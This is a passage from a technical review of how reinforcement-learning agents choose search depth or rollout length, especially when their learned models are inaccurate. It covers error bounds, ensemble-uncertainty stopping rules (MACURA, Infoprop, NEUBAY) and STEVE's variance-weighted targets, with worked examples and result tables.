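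*PACE* (2026) gives a general condition under which varying depth helps, although its depth is the number of planned steps the agent carries out before it decides again. Suppose an agent with a fixed depth reaches some situation with probability ρ, and another depth there would raise its chance of success by Δ. Changing the depth only in that situation then raises the overall chance of success by ρ × Δ. For example, if the situation comes up in 20% of runs and the gain there is 10 percentage points, overall success rises by 2 points. If such a situation exists even for the best fixed depth, an adaptive rule can beat every fixed depth. The result does not cover how the agent would recognize the situation.

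Search depth can also vary without an explicit rule. *OptionZero* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search with learned sequences of actions, so one branch can cover several moves. Across 26 Atari games, its searches were shallow in most states and deep in some.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fits the depth to human behaviour, so it does not need an optimal value. Its model learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. As in QL-DQN, each depth has its own estimate of the value beyond it. A separate component weights the policies according to the state.

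They fitted the model to 52 people in a simulated street-crossing task and 47 in a driving task. On held-out episodes, it correctly predicted 64.7% and 71.8% of people's actions, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method, which uses a single policy with no limit on foresight. The standard method differs in several ways, so foresight may not explain the whole gain. The model also estimates how far ahead people seem to plan in each state, which may differ from how far ahead they should plan.

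## Choosing the depth when the model is inaccurate

In most of the methods so far, the agent knows exactly what its actions do, from a map, the rules of a game or an exact simulator. An agent that learns this from experience has to search with a model that is partly wrong. Each extra step of search still makes it rely less on its stored values, but also adds another prediction error. These errors compound because the model predicts each state from its previous prediction, which may already be wrong.

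### How the best depth depends on both errors

Suppose the stored values are wrong by up to e, and the model's predicted reward is wrong by up to m for the first step, 2m for the second, 3m for the third, and so on. Leave aside the error from reading the stored value in slightly the wrong state. The estimate for a plan of d steps is then wrong by at most

$$\gamma^d e + m\,(1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots + d\gamma^{d-1})$$

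Going from depth d − 1 to depth d lowers the part of the error due to stored values by γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ)e and raises the part due to the model by γ^(d−1) × d × m. So a deeper search helps as long as d × m is less than (1 − γ)e. With γ = 0.9 and e = 10, d × m must be less than 1. The table gives the largest possible error.

| Model error m | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 6 | d = 13 | d = 20 | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
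| 0.3 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 20.3 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 6 |
| 0.075 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 0 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | no limit |

Halving the model's error roughly doubles the best depth. The model is usually more accurate in states the agent has visited often, so the best depth differs between states. If m is 0.3 in half the states and 0.075 in the other half, the best single depth is 5, with an average limit of 8.0. Searching to depth 3 in the first half and 13 in the second lowers the average to 7.3.

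*HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon of an agent with a learned model on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long, and on three of the tasks the agent's reward was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at its normal horizon of 6.

### Why little data favours a short horizon

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved an upper bound on the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. Their agent estimates a model from data and solves it exactly, so it doesn't need stored values. To plan less far ahead, it uses a discount factor γ_p lower than the problem's own γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps away count for little, so T_p = 1/(1 − γ_p) serves as the planning horizon. The true horizon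 is T = 1/(1 − γ).

The loss is the largest shortfall, in any state, of the agent's policy compared with the best policy, judged in the real problem with the true γ. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, the agent knows them, and it has tried each action n times in each state. Rewritten in terms of horizons, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − p

$$\text{loss} \le R\,(T - T_p) + 2R\,T_p^2\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SAN}{p}}$$

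where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ_p for some set of transition probabilities.

R(T − T_p) is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when the planning horizon T_p equals the true horizon T. The remaining loss comes from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data but grows with the square of T_p.

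N also grows with the horizon. If the agent plans only for the immediate reward and no two actions tie, exactly one policy can be optimal. As γ_p approaches 1, at least A^(S−2) policies can be optimal. With ten states and two actions, N rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting. When data is limited, having more candidate policies makes it more likely that a bad one will look best by chance.

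If we treat N as constant, the limit is lowest at a planning horizon proportional to √n, so four times as much data doubles the best horizon. However, the formula is far too pessimistic for choosing the horizon. With ten states, two actions, p = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies counted, the limit is lowest at about 4 steps when there are 2,000 samples of each action in each state. With 25 samples, it is lowest when the agent considers only the immediate reward.

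The best horizons in the experiment were longer than that. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with a true discount factor of γ = 0.99, and for each problem drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but on average it stayed below about 0.65. Planning with the true discount factor gave worse policies. Short horizons work well in these problems because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the present choice soon stops mattering.

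No single discount factor was best for every amount of data. The agent came close to the best one for each amount by using cross-validation, planning on part of the data and testing the policy on a model built from the rest.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when the model was exact but search was limited. They ran UCT with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, conclude that a shorter horizon may be especially helpful when the agent can't observe the full state.

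### Stopping where the model is unsure

These results give one horizon for a whole problem. To choose the horizon state by state, an agent needs an estimate of where its model is reliable. The usual method is to train an ensemble, several neural networks that learn the same task from different samples of the data or different starting weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where training data is scarce. This disagreement is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is separate from real randomness, since the networks can all predict the same probabilities for a random outcome.

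Most of these methods use rollouts instead of a search over all actions. The agent starts from a state it has visited, simulates some steps with its current policy, and learns from them as if they had happened. Rollout length therefore differs from lookahead depth, but choosing either involves the same tradeoff between errors in the stored values and errors in the model.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) apply this to an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. Such agents tend to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, as Hallak and colleagues' Atari agents did, so most methods penalize these actions and keep rollouts short. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, doesn't penalize them, and it sets no fixed limit on rollout length other than the end of the episode. It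 trains 100 networks, picks one for each rollout, and ends the rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. To test whether such long rollouts mattered, Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the level that 99.9%, 99% or 90% of the dataset falls below. The table gives the average scores, where 100 is about expert level.

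| Benchmark | Highest level in the data | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 tasks | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 tasks | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit robot hand, 3 tasks | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze, 4 tasks | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

Short rollouts failed because they relied on the agent's overestimated values. If a stored value is 50 too high and γ is 0.99, an error of 47.5 remains after 5 steps, 18.3 after 100 and 0.3 after 500. This is consistent with the rule in the example above, where the best depth is about (1 − γ)e/m. When m is 0.15, raising e from 10 to 100 raises the best depth from 6 to 66. But all four versions used settings tuned for the highest cut-off, so the table may exaggerate the harm from short rollouts.

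NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best competing method had a higher average on each benchmark, for example 83.6 against 80.1 on D4RL locomotion. NEUBAY did worst on the six AntMaze datasets, where a simulated ant must find its way through a maze. It averaged 28.8, while the best other method with a learned model scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common practice, but an agent that had only the dataset couldn't do it.

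### Rollouts for an agent that keeps exploring

Earlier versions of the stopping rule were for agents that keep collecting experience. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, proposed MACURA, which compares the networks' disagreement with a threshold after every simulated step. If the disagreement is below the threshold, the agent keeps the step and continues. Otherwise, it discards the step and ends the rollout. Rollouts are limited to ten steps. To set the threshold, MACURA takes the 95th percentile of disagreement on the first steps of rollouts, averages it over training so far, and multiplies it by a factor the user sets.

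They prove that the policy's real reward over such rollouts is at least its simulated reward minus a penalty. For t steps, the penalty is

$$2R\,\Delta\,(1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots + t\gamma^{t-1})$$

where R is the largest reward and Δ is the model's largest error in the trusted region. This grows with length in the same way as the model's error in the example, with m = 2RΔ. The limit of ten steps is there because the threshold restricts the error of each step but not the total.

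On MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard robot-control tasks, MACURA learned substantially faster than two earlier methods, especially on the complex Humanoid and Ant tasks. One of the earlier methods, MBPO, lengthens its rollouts on a fixed schedule. Unlike the earlier methods, MACURA also added random variation to its actions to explore. Without this exploration, it did substantially worse on Humanoid, so its rollout rule doesn't account for the whole gain.

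*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) then added a limit on the total error. Its method, Infoprop, estimates how much information about the real next state, in bits, each step loses to model error. It ends the rollout if a single step loses more information than 99% of predictions on real data do, or if the total loss exceeds 100 times that of a very precise prediction. For example, if a very precise prediction loses 0.02 bits, the total may reach 2 bits, so a rollout that loses 0.05 bits per step ends after 40 steps. Infoprop also removes the part of the simulated randomness that comes from disagreement between the networks.

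With this rule, rollouts could be up to 100 steps long, and the simulated data still matched the real data more closely than MACURA's did. The agent performed as well as or better than MACURA on the main tasks, but its learning was unstable on Humanoid, so more accurate rollouts don't guarantee better learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the most likely cause of the instability is that the value network overfits to the simulated data.

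*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) applies a stopping rule while training the model. The model predicts up to 32 steps from its own earlier predictions, and training stops each batch of rollouts when its networks disagree too much. On data from a simulated four-legged robot, this took 72% fewer predicted steps than always predicting 32 steps ahead. A fixed length of 8 steps saved 66%, and its error was lower than the adaptive rule's over 32 steps (0.274 against 0.288) but higher over 160 steps (0.458 against 0.389).

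### Letting a trained policy choose the length

*Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein, 2022) treats the choice of rollout length as a separate decision problem, as in the theory of metareasoning. Every 10,000 steps of training, a second agent multiplies the length by 1.5, halves it or leaves it unchanged. It chooses based on the number of real steps remaining, the current length, the policy's performance, and the model's errors in predicting total reward and episode length. Its reward is the improvement in the policy since its last choice. These improvements add up to the quality of the final policy, so the agent can benefit from accepting a temporary drop in performance.

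This agent trained on 2,000 complete learning runs in a simulator and was then tested on versions of the tasks with changed physics, such as stronger gravity. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Rollout length | MountainCar | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model) | −188.9 | −151.3 |
| 16 | −166.0 | −142.8 |
| 32 | −170.0 | −148.1 |
| Rises to 32, then falls to 0 | −165.8 | −140.5 |
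| Chosen by the trained agent | −160.0 | −130.7 |

The gains over the best schedule are several points, with standard errors of about 1.4 on MountainCar and 3.6 on Acrobot. But training the second agent took about 300 million simulated steps for MountainCar alone, which is worthwhile only if a simulator is available and experience on the real task is much harder to get. The length is also the same for all states at any given time.

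On Acrobot, the trained agent ended up not using the model at all. This does not contradict Jiang and colleagues' result that more data favours longer horizons, because their agent had no stored values. When an agent learns both a model and values, more data reduces both m and e, and the best depth depends on their ratio. If the values improve faster than the model, the best rollout gets shorter.

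### Weighting several lengths at once

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduces STEVE, a method that improves the targets used to train the agent's value estimates by combining several lookahead lengths instead of choosing one. For each real step, STEVE calculates a target for every number of simulated steps from zero to a maximum. It calculates each target 64 times, using every combination of four transition models, four reward models and four value networks. The final target is an average over all lengths, with each length weighted by the inverse of the variance of its 64 results.

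For example, suppose the targets for zero, one and two simulated steps are 20, 14 and 12, with variances of 4, 1 and 4. The weights are the inverses of the variances, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, so the final target is about 14.7, close to the one-step target. In a state where the model was more reliable, the two-step target would get more weight.

Buckman and colleagues first tested STEVE on a row of 100 states with a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time. A fixed rollout length made the value estimates diverge, while STEVE learned the right values about twice as fast as ordinary learning without a model. On simulated robots, STEVE matched or beat the other methods on every task and was the only one to learn much within 5 million steps on the four hardest. When they replaced STEVE's weights with equal ones, the agent learned quickly at first but then fell behind ordinary learning, although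 they ran this test only twice. On Humanoid, STEVE soon gave the model almost no weight, so part of its advantage there may come from averaging several value networks.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) set the horizon for each state directly. It trained an estimate of the total model error that builds up around a state, the same way agents learn values, and used that estimate to limit how far the agent plans from there.

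### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Disagreement between the networks can't reveal an error they all share. Buckman and colleagues say they found no reliable way to estimate such errors, so STEVE ignores them. Suppose the networks in the example agree on a wrong two-step target of 30, with a variance of 0.25. That target gets 76% of the weight, and the final target rises to 26.5. Infoprop similarly assumes that the networks' average prediction has no systematic error in the region where the agent uses the model.

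The results also depend on how the agent measures disagreement. When Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced MACURA's measure with one from an earlier method, learning diverged. Zymla and colleagues tried replacing the ensemble with a single network and switching off random parts of it. Their stopping rule became clearly active only when they switched off 80% of the parts.

Most of the thresholds are relative. MACURA bases its threshold on the model's current level of disagreement, so most first steps pass even when the model is poor everywhere. Frauenknecht and colleagues tried two fixed thresholds, and both made learning unstable. A threshold that is too strict also makes learning unstable, probably because the agent then trains on too narrow a range of data.

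Even a correct estimate of prediction error may not show how far to plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task with distant goals, and the version with the lowest one-step error planned worst. One possible reason is that a more accurate model leads the planner to commit to near-maximal actions. But the versions also differed in how much history they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.
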